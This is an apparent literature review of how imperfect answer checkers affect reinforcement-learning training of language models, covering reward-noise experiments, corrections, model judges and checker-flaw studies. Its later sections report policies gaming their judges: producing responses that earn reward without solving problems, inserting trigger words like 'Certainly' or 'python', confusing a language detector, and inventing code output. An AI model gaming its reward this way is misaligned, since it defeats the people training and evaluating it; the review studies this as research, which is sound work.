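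Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole questions because they expected separate flips for each rollout to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found the opposite. They trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and rewarded the share of tests passed. They then measured the same share on 90 other problems, without flips. The table gives the best score from each setting with a flip rate of 10%:

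| What each flip reverses | Qwen3, 8B | GLM4, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results of one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single test result | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reward flips that affected the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while separate flips lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the noisy settings were run only once or twice, but the pattern was the same for both models.

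Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage in it. On the ellipse question, the three right rollouts would get −1.29 and the five wrong ones +0.77. At a flip rate of 10%, nine groups push in the right direction for every one that pushes in the wrong direction. A group whose rewards are all equal has no effect, flipped or not. Flipping rewards separately can create differences within such a group. If all eight rollouts are right and each reward has a 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one flips. If only one flips, that rollout gets a large negative advantage. A well-trained policy produces many all-right groups, which probably explains at least part of the difference in the table.

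Plesner and colleagues tested higher rates of whole-group flips on Qwen3-8B, with three to six runs per setting. The average of two late evaluations stayed within a point of the clean score up to 20% flips, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped sharply at 40% and above. The differences up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty, as the 95% interval at 20% flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The team also trained the model on 250 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, which are closer to an entrance exam. Its score on 198 other questions rose from 54.0% before training to a best of 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% flips, but each figure comes from a single run.

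The flips in these Python experiments were also easier to recover from than real checker errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so the reward for a problem was usually correct the next time, but a real checker with a rule that rejects 3/4 because the answer key lists 0.75 will reject it every time.

### Why other studies find large losses

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the training. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower learning lowered the final score. They also used a KL penalty, which can make the drop permanent, and omitted ratio clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised the score with noisy rewards by about six points.

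Checkers with the same overall error rate can also distribute their errors very differently. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the rejections are random, J is 0.9 on every question and the policy can still learn from all of them. If the checker instead rejects every right answer to a tenth of the questions, and all questions are equally difficult, J is 0 on that tenth and 1 on the rest, so the policy learns nothing from that tenth, however long training lasts.

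A wrong key can be worse still. The checker rejects every right answer to that question, so ρ⁻ is 1, and accepts any answer that matches the key, so ρ⁺ is above zero and J is negative. Training therefore makes the policy worse at that question, even if the average J over the dataset is high. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys, which came from the model's own mistakes, make J negative in this way. The performance losses they report are therefore compatible with the mild effects of random flips.

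### Repairing the rejections

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how many rejections were mistaken and then trained with most of these mistakes corrected. They started with Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems, and generated four responses to each with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models reviewed these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be right. The researchers inspected 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with only one.

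Even with these mistakes, the checker probably recognised about nine in ten right answers, which fits the recall of rule-based checkers in other tests. There were four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total, so the checker accepted close to 774,000 if nearly all had a boxed answer.

Most mistaken rejections involved words in the answer or the key. Formatting and notation came next. In one case, the key was a full sentence giving the rents of two kinds of room as 240 and 210 yuan, and the model boxed only the two amounts with labels. The problem was worst in CN_K12, a set of Chinese school problems, where more than half of the rejected responses were right.

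Xu and colleagues then tracked rejections while training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 hard problems, with a group of eight rollouts per problem. About 20% of all rollouts were right answers that the checker rejected. Early in training, the checker found no right answer in 50% of the groups, while the language models found none in 35%. About 15% of the groups therefore contained a right answer but had no effect on training. This gap narrowed later, but by the end the checker had wrongly rejected at least one answer on roughly half of the problems.

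Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to recognise such mistakes. It runs only when the rules reject an answer, and it receives the question, the key and the extracted answer. If it replies "True", the rollout gets full reward. Xu and colleagues trained the same models with and without it:

| Starting model and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
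|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

The average gain was 2.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, and training took about 6% longer. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues selected because rule-based checkers misjudge their answers. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Those tests may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier graded them, and training with the more lenient checker does less to teach a model to write answers in the form that Prime Verifier accepts.

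These gains are probably larger than a typical project would see, because Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the rules had already rejected correct answers. TinyV can also accept wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported. That rate matters because if TinyV halved a 10% false-negative rate but accepted 5% of wrong answers, J would stay at 0.9.

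Training only on answers that are easy to check avoids the problem but has a drawback too. Xu and colleagues trained the same two models on 5,000 problems with simple answers from DeepScaleR, using only a rule-based checker. The models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, well below the models trained on Big-Math with the same checker. The two datasets differ in other ways, so easier checking may not be the only cause.

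### Correcting for a known error rate

A training program can also adjust the update for the checker's average error rate without fixing individual mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe two such corrections from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

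The backward correction estimates the true reward from the recorded one. On average, the recorded reward r equals ρ⁺ plus J times the true reward, so the program subtracts ρ⁺ and divides by J:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho^+}{J}$$

For the checker with a 20% false-negative rate and a 5% false-positive rate, an accepted answer now gets a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. The checker accepts a right answer 80% of the time, so the average reward for a right answer is 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07, or about 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0. These averages match the rewards from a faultless checker, although each individual reward is still slightly off or badly wrong.

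The backward correction requires both error rates and becomes unstable when J is small. With 40% flips, an accepted answer gets a reward of 3 and a rejected one gets −2, so a single flip changes the reward by 5.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It aims to make the average update point in the same direction as it would with a faultless checker, though the size may differ. It can do this by giving each accepted rollout a weight of ρ⁻ and each rejected one a weight of ρ⁻ − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A right answer's average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong answer's is 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.75, which is −J. Training penalizes wrong answers and, on average, leaves right ones alone, so the share of right answers grows. The false-positive rate changes only how strongly wrong answers are penalized.

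The program can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small judge model. Suppose the checker accepts 540 of 1,000 answers, all of them right, and rejects 460. If the judge finds six right answers among 46 rejected ones, there are probably about 60 among all 460. The checker has then rejected about 60 of 600 right answers, a false-negative rate of 10%.

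Because GRPO's advantage formula cancels any shift or stretch of the rewards, Cai and colleagues apply the corrections after the group calculation.

In a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Gupta and Joshi also cite El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a similar method, estimated their reward models' error rates on labelled examples, and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics.

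Correction should matter less when the error rates are the same for every question and there is no KL penalty. The uncorrected update then points in the right direction on average, and dividing by J makes it larger, much as a higher learning rate would. With a KL penalty, restoring the size of the reward can also raise the final accuracy.

Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. In practice, wrongful rejections tend to cluster on particular questions, so a correction based on the average error rate is too weak for those questions and too strong for the rest. Wrong answer keys also break the assumption, and a correction of this kind failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong keys. Rechecking rejected answers, as TinyV does, avoids the assumption because it changes individual rewards.

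Leaving errors uncorrected can also damage abilities outside the training task. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science.

### Random rewards that still helped

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so it should have taught the model nothing. Gupta and Joshi, who review the dispute over this finding, report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

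Shao and colleagues point to ratio clipping, which can make random updates reinforce the model's existing habits. Suppose the allowed range for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but it can reach the lower limit at 0.72. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in this token's probability but no increases. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits. Over many random updates, likely tokens gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code. If this habit is correlated with right answers, strengthening it raises the score.

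*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to guide training. It also reports that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, and attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems may have been in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. These results are strong evidence that Qwen had been trained on many of the MATH-500 problems, but weaker evidence that memorization caused the whole 21.4-point gain, because the new benchmark's problems also differ from those in MATH-500.

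The third explanation is that random rewards can help any model that is already good at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic. With random rewards, Qwen kept a reasonable score in mathematics, while Llama did not improve meaningfully. Both models improved on two kinds of logic task that suited them, but neither improved meaningfully on harder logic problems. Since Llama also improved on some tasks, a peculiarity of Qwen's mathematical training data cannot explain all the gains. True rewards still gave the best results overall.

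These explanations can all be partly true. Clipping could determine which habits become more common, while memory or existing skill could determine whether those habits raise the score. Some of the 21.4 points may also come from correcting for an unsuitable chat template, as with the format reward.

Gupta and Joshi recommend training with random rewards and with format-only rewards as controls, and testing on problems newer than the model. Rastogi and colleagues report no such control runs for Aryabhata 2, so we don't know how much of its improvement depended on checking answers. The January 2026 JEE Main papers are newer than its base model, and its total gain on them was only half a point.

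## Can a language model judge the answers better?

A model judge is a language model that decides whether the policy's answer matches the reference answer. It can recognise matches that fixed rules miss, such as "sodium chloride" and "NaCl", or 45° and π/4 in a question about an angle. But it can also accept wrong answers that fixed rules would reject, and the policy may learn to produce them.

### From verdict to reward

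Studies differ in how much text they give the judge. Huang and colleagues gave their untrained judges only the extracted answer and the reference answer, because extra context encouraged overthinking. Judges trained for the task also received the question, which can settle whether two notations mean the same thing. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the judge the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response. A judge can also read the whole solution, which helps when a program can't find the final answer.

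The prompt asks for a verdict in a fixed form, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and a program uses this number as the reward. Su and colleagues also tested a soft reward based on the judge's confidence:

$$r = \frac{p(1)}{p(0)+p(1)}$$

where p(1) and p(0) are the judge's probabilities for the two verdicts. If p(1) is 0.60 and p(0) is 0.20, with the rest on other tokens, the reward is 0.75.

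Soft rewards gave scores 1.5 to 5.3 points higher than binary rewards on college-level exam questions from 48 subjects, with the answer options removed. On school mathematics, the difference was at most 0.8 points in either direction. The judge probably gave few intermediate rewards in mathematics. In a sample of 3,000 soft rewards for mathematical answers, 91% were below 0.1 or at least 0.9.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in the judge's confidence, as it does with small format rewards. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the judge gives seven of them 0.02 and the eighth 0.10, the eighth gets the same advantage as it would if it were the only right answer in the group.

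Huang and colleagues call a judge generative if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and discriminative if it outputs only the verdict. Reasoning helps when two answers take several steps to compare, but it takes time. When *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited judges to eight tokens, the ones that reason first returned no valid verdicts. The terms vary between papers. Su and colleagues, for example, call their judge generative although it outputs only a verdict.

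### Rules first, judge second

A hybrid checker applies the rules first and sends only the rejected answers to the judge. The judge can't overturn an acceptance, so the precision of the rules' accepted answers stays the same. This order also saves computation because the rules accept most correct answers almost instantly.

The rules' wrong acceptances are also final. Aryabhata 2's numeric rule accepts an answer of 0 when the key is 0.000032, so a judge placed after the rule would never receive that answer.

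Huang and colleagues tested judges on answers that math-verify had rejected. A judge that guessed at random had a precision of 0.17, so roughly one in six of these answers was right. The table shows averages over four mathematics datasets:

| Judge | Output | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | Reasoning and verdict | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained | Reasoning and verdict | 0.79 | 0.59 |
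| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, fine-tuned | Reasoning and verdict | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia, fine-tuned | Verdict only | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier (1.5B), fine-tuned | Reasoning and verdict | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The smallest untrained judge recovered about half of the right answers that the rules had missed, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. These errors matter less when the judge is combined with the rules, because the rules accept most of the answers. On DeepScaleR, adding this judge raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. On the harder Skywork-OR1 problems, recall rose from 87.7% to 90.3%, but precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4%. The same judge accepted only 77.4% of right answers when used alone on DeepScaleR, because small models often reason at unnecessary length about simple comparisons.

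On hard questions a judge's precision can be very low, because few of the answers that the rules reject are right. If only 10 of 1,000 rejected answers are right, a judge that accepts half of the right ones and 3% of the wrong ones accepts 5 right answers and about 30 wrong ones.

Youden's index J gives a rough test of whether adding a judge helps. If the rules accept a share R of right answers and no wrong ones, and the judge accepts a share q of the right answers it receives and a share f of the wrong ones, the judge changes J by

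$$(1-R)\,q - f$$

If the rules recognise 93% of right answers and the judge recovers half of the rest, the judge raises the share of right answers accepted by 3.5 percentage points. It then lowers J if it accepts more than 3.5% of wrong answers. If the rules recognise only 47% of right answers, as math-verify did on general science, that limit rises to 26.5%. This calculation treats the judge's errors as random, so it doesn't cover a policy that learns to exploit the judge.

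### Training with a hybrid checker

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of checker on two mathematics datasets and a general-science one, using eight rollouts per question and no KL penalty. The mathematics columns show the average over six tests, and the science column shows the score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Each score comes from a run's best checkpoint, and a dash means they report no such run.

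| Checker | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only (math-verify) | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then untrained 1.5B judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the best hybrid scored 2.3 points higher than the rules alone, and longer training with the rules did not close the gap. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, which is most of an extra day for runs of about three days on 32 H100 processors.

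On general science, where the rules miss more than half of correct answers, general-verifier raised the score by 3.6 points, or about seven questions on a 198-question test. Huang and colleagues report one run per setting, so the exact gains are uncertain, but general-verifier beat the rules on all three datasets.

R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, in the last row, is the exception. It was fine-tuned from the untrained judge that produced the best DeepScaleR score, and it was more accurate than that judge on the fixed test. But models trained with it did worse than models trained with rules alone on two of the three datasets.

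### How the policy gamed a more accurate judge

To build this judge, Huang and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR questions and had GPT-4o label the answers. The untrained judge assessed each answer eight times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of these assessments that agreed with GPT-4o.

During training, Huang and colleagues also measured an oracle reward, an estimate of what a faultless checker would give. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers. On DeepScaleR, the training and oracle rewards stayed close for about 450 steps, then the training reward rose sharply while the oracle reward fell steeply and test accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to get reward from the judge without solving the problems. The best-checkpoint score of 55.6 does not show most of this decline. The two rewards diverged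 at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on general science.

The accuracy test did not reveal this weakness because it used responses from a model that was trying to solve the problems. It measured how often the judge misjudged ordinary answers, but training also rewards unusual responses that such a test may never contain. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 50% of an unusual type of wrong response that makes up one in 100,000 test cases. That type adds only 0.0005 percentage points to the measured error rate. But on a question the policy can't solve, it gets an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0.02, so training will make it more common once the policy has produced it a few times.

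Huang and colleagues also tested judges on answers designed to mislead them. Fine-tuning made their judge worse on one kind of misleading answer, raising its error rate from 21.7% to 35.0%, but better on another. Before fine-tuning, the judge had error rates of 5% to 26% on the six kinds reported in the main text, yet the policy never exploited that version in training. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find these errors. If so, the absence of exploitation by a 7-billion-parameter policy doesn't show that the same judge is safe to use with a stronger policy.

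The discriminative judge xVerify-3B-Ia did much better, with error rates of at most 1.1% on the same six kinds. In a training run on DeepScaleR, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and the policy's AIME 2024 score rose to 21.7% with no collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge that writes no reasoning is harder to mislead because there is no intermediate text for the input to steer. This is plausible, but xVerify is also twice as large as the judge that failed and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output format.

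Other experiments found similar failures. Gupta and Joshi report that training against a weak judge has ended with the judge accepting nearly all outputs even though they had no content. In another experiment they cite, five of ten runs collapsed although the runs differed only in random seed, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. Fine-tuning that judge on inputs that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but another search found new inputs that it wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

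A stronger judge makes fewer errors but still makes some. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended medical and science questions. A judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the judge's decisions. In science, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed with the panel's majority on 24% of criteria, mostly by marking criteria as met when the panel did not. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, disagreed on 8%.

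With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Criteria such as "explains the cause" are more open to interpretation than an answer key, so these percentages probably overstate the risk for exam questions.

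### Answers that are mathematical objects

Rules work less well when the answer is a matrix, an inequality or a piecewise function. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested other judges on the 168 cases where math-verify and o3 had disagreed. They had started with 200 disagreements, half where only math-verify accepted the answer and half where only o3 did, and kept those on which two human annotators gave the same verdict.

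One study compared math-verify with 13 model judges and published results for nine of the judges. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the annotators in 95.2% of cases, slightly more often than o3, and even the small general model Qwen3-4B reached 92.3%. The four judges fine-tuned for checking answers did worse, at 81.6% to 91.7%, although the largest had 32 billion parameters.

math-verify made both kinds of error. Its published precision and recall imply that it rejected 70 right answers and accepted 88 wrong ones. These counts don't give error rates, but they are a reason to doubt that math-verify is as precise on complicated answers as on short ones. A hybrid checker would let all 88 wrong answers through, because its judge receives only what the rules reject.

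Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three checkers on two datasets. DeepScaleR consists mostly of competition problems with short answers. The Principia Collection has 248,748 synthetic graduate-level problems whose answers are all mathematical objects. The table gives the average score across tests with mathematical-object, multiple-choice and numerical answers. The model averaged 13.3 before training.

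| Checker | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, replacing the rules with even the strongest judge raised the score by less than two points. On the Principia Collection, it almost doubled the score. Accuracy also rose from 12.5% to 22.7% on AIME 2024, where the answers are plain numbers, so the improvement did not come only from the policy learning to write answers in a form the judge accepts. But the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had also written the problems and produced the reference answers by majority vote, so it may have been unusually well suited to judging them.

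Training on the Principia Collection with General-verifier as the judge left the policy worse than before, although the same verifier had helped in Huang and colleagues' runs. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect judge can badly damage training. The policy may instead have learned to game the judge. Its AIME 2024 score fell to 0.4%, which looks more like a collapse than slow learning, but Aggarwal and colleagues report no oracle reward that could confirm gaming.

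### Where specialised and general judges fail

VerifyBench tests judges across four subjects. Li and colleagues collected 3,989 questions at university or competition level and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer each one. Human annotators labelled the responses. The table shows each judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators' labels, followed by its recall. Each judge read the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens.

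| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B-Ia (specialised) | 81% / 57% | 92% / 92% | 95% / 96% | 89% / 90% |
| general-verifier (specialised) | 69% / 88% | 94% / 98% | 75% / 89% | 73% / 86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (specialised) | 76% / 81% | 89% / 90% | 81% / 86% | 78% / 79% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 85% / 80% | 97% / 99% | 93% / 96% | 84% / 93% |
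| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (general) | 78% / 59% | 92% / 92% | 90% / 86% | 62% / 35% |

The xVerify judge that had resisted gaming missed 43% of correct answers in mathematics. If it were the only checker, the policy would miss out on much of its reward. In a hybrid, it would only have to recover correct answers that the rules had missed.

General-verifier has the opposite weakness, which is accepting wrong answers. In mathematics it missed only 12% of right answers, but 31% of its verdicts were wrong, so it must have accepted a wrong answer in at least 19% of all cases. It is a specialised judge, so it doesn't fit Li and colleagues' description of specialised judges as strict and general ones as lenient. Gupta and Joshi also find that judges usually lean towards accepting answers, with exceptions such as a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

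Li and colleagues recommend having a lenient general judge check answers first, then a strict specialised judge recheck those it accepts. Requiring both judges to accept an answer should raise precision but lower recall. A hybrid that accepts an answer when either the rules or a judge accepts it has the reverse effect. Li and colleagues did not test their arrangement in training.

Su and colleagues found that a judge can also fail when used with a new policy. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on responses from a Qwen2.5-7B policy during its training. With the simplest of three training algorithms, this judge raised the policy's score on the exam questions from 15.0% to 31.2%, compared with 24.2% for exact matching. The same judge without fine-tuning reduced the score to 10.9%, and to 0.3% with another algorithm. Su and colleagues attribute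 this to its low confidence in right answers, which distorts soft rewards.

DeepSeek-Math-7B scored lower in school mathematics when trained with the fine-tuned judge than with exact matching. It scored 49.3% with exact matching, 40.6% with the judge's soft rewards and 23.1% with its binary rewards. It scored 49.7% with the 72-billion-parameter judge, so the smaller, fine-tuned judge may have learned to assess answers written in Qwen's style rather than to compare answers in general.

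The main exam results may also overstate how well Su and colleagues' judge works, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was both the judge's teacher and the grader of the policy's test answers. A policy that learned the teacher's mistakes would get a higher score because of them. In a check of 500 answers, this grader agreed with people on 94% of answers in science and engineering, but only 89% in applied sciences such as medicine and agriculture.

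### When a judge is worth its cost

A judge adds little when the answer is an option letter and the program can find it. In *StructVRM*, Xiangxiang Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) estimated that rules can check 62.88% of real exam questions, mainly multiple-choice questions and those with a single blank. In training, they used rules to check multiple-choice questions and sent multi-part and open-ended ones to a judge that gave credit for each part. The judge agreed with experts on 96.83% of a test set.

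Without this judge, the trained model's average on a four-subject science test fell from 79.2 to 76.7. In mathematics, physics and chemistry, almost all of the drop came from free-form rather than multiple-choice questions. Sorting questions by type also keeps the policy from earning reward by satisfying the judge on questions that a rule can check.

Judges that do better on a fixed test don't always improve training by much. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which xVerify was far more accurate than math-verify at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The P1 physics team got worse results when it added a judge to its rules. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Combining several judges' votes helps less than it seems to,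 because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Another study that Gupta and Joshi review estimates that the votes of nine leading models are worth about two independent votes.

The added computation depends on the judge's size and on how many answers reach it. TinyV, which also checks only the answers that the rules reject, added about 6% to training time, compared with 25.7% for Huang and colleagues' hybrid. Memory is a separate limit, and Aryabhata 2 had already dropped its KL penalty because of it. Huang and colleagues moved the judge off the processors whenever it was idle. Oracle checks require further resources, since a team that trains against a judge needs a better judge, or people, to notice when the judge's rewards diverge from the oracle's.

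A language model judge could help Aryabhata 2 mainly on fill-in questions whose answers are formulas, names or quantities in unusual units. Rastogi and colleagues do not report what share of rejected answers the judge accepted in the final evaluation, which would indicate how many right answers the rules still miss.

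## What happens when wrong answers are rewarded?

When a policy exploits a model judge's errors, outsiders rarely know exactly which responses the judge wrongly accepts or how common they were before training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) controlled both in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by starting with a faultless checker, adding one known flaw at a time and training the same models against each version.

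The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. A program can generate endless questions of this kind and always knows the answer, so the team could track the oracle reward at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four rollouts on each of 64 new questions per step. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct on 500 further questions:

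| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects responses with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
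| Rejects responses without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The starting scores exaggerate the gains. At a lower sampling temperature of 0.6, the untrained Qwen model already got 53.3% right.

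### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four patterns in the oracle reward. In an ideal run, it rises as it would with a perfect checker. In a delayed run, it rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below that level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

Random errors mostly caused delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Systematic rejections also caused only delays, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, so almost no right answer earned a reward at first. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic.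 A model can get around the rejections this way only if the checker accepts another form of the right answer.

Wrongly accepted answers had more varied effects. When the checker accepted near misses, the policy learned to give close answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so most groups contained only rewards of 1 and had no effect on training. The policy stopped improving because getting the last digits right earned no extra reward.

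When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy began its responses with that word and otherwise reasoned much as before. Learning stopped once every response contained it. This Qwen model could still solve the questions. Given 16 attempts at each, it solved 90.0% at least once, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with a faultless checker.

The word "python" caused a collapse by leading the policy to write Python-style code. Nothing ran the code, so the policy made up the output. In one printed example, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. Even with 16 attempts, the Qwen model solved only 4.0% of questions.

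The same three outcomes appeared in repeated runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Conditional advantage

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measured how a trigger relates to correctness before training. They take the responses that contain trigger t, call this set S_t, and average the advantages that a faultless checker would give them:

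$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where A*(y_i) is the advantage of response y_i under the oracle reward. They call C(t) the conditional advantage. For example, if two of four rollouts are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that occurs in both right rollouts and one wrong rollout has a conditional advantage of +1/3. A phrase that occurs in one right rollout and both wrong ones has −1/3.

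The team then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

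Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Training towards right answers made these phrases more common anyway, and the false rewards then removed the incentive to improve further. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to a collapse if they were frequent. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt without answering. Rarer phrases of this kind tended to die out, and the runs went almost as well as with a faultless checker.

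A response with the trigger earns the reward even when it is wrong, which gives it an advantage over wrong responses without the trigger. This advantage shrinks as the policy learns the task, because more of the other responses earn the reward too. The trigger's frequency probably matters because a rare trigger may not spread before the advantage is gone.

All the phrases occurred in 5% to 15% of responses before training, so even the "rare" ones were fairly common. A real checker's worst flaw might involve a response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, and the experiment doesn't show when a policy would find such a flaw. Computing the conditional advantage also requires knowing which responses are right and what the trigger is.

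Some systematic errors were hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell in a certain range, most runs were only delayed, because the policy rarely produced responses of that length. Errors also did less harm when they were less consistent. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed, and when it did so 50% of the time, training went nearly as well as with a faultless checker.

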